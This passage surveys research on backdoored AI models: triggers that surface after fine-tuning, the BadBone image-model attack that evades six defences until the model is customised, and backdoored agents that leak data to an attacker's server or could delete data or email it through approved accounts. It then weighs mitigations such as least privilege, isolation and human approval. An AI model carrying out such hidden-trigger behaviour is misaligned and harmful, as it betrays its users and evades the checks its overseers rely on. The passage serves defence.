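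Broader evidence supports testing after every stage. Hu and colleagues' backdoor became far more visible after SFT, and in the Alignment Forum replication some backdoors faded and came back. BadBone, an attack on image models, is a more extreme case. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026), its trigger worked on 0.10% of images before the victim adapted the model, the same rate as for a clean model, and on close to 99% afterwards. Most of the downloaded models passed as clean when tested with six published defences. Nobody appears to have shown the same attack on a language model, but scanning a downloaded model can't rule out a backdoor in what the developer builds from it.

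In the Help Net Security report, Microsoft advises giving deployed agents only the permissions they need, running their code in an isolated environment, restricting their outgoing network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. These standard security practices should still work against a backdoor that every scanner has missed, though none of the experiments measured how much harm they prevent. In Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, the agents leaked data by contacting the attacker's server, and a list of approved addresses would have blocked that contact. The researchers note that an attacker could instead train the agent to delete data or email it through an approved account. The help-desk assistant may need to send email, so the developer would have to rely on human approval for that action.
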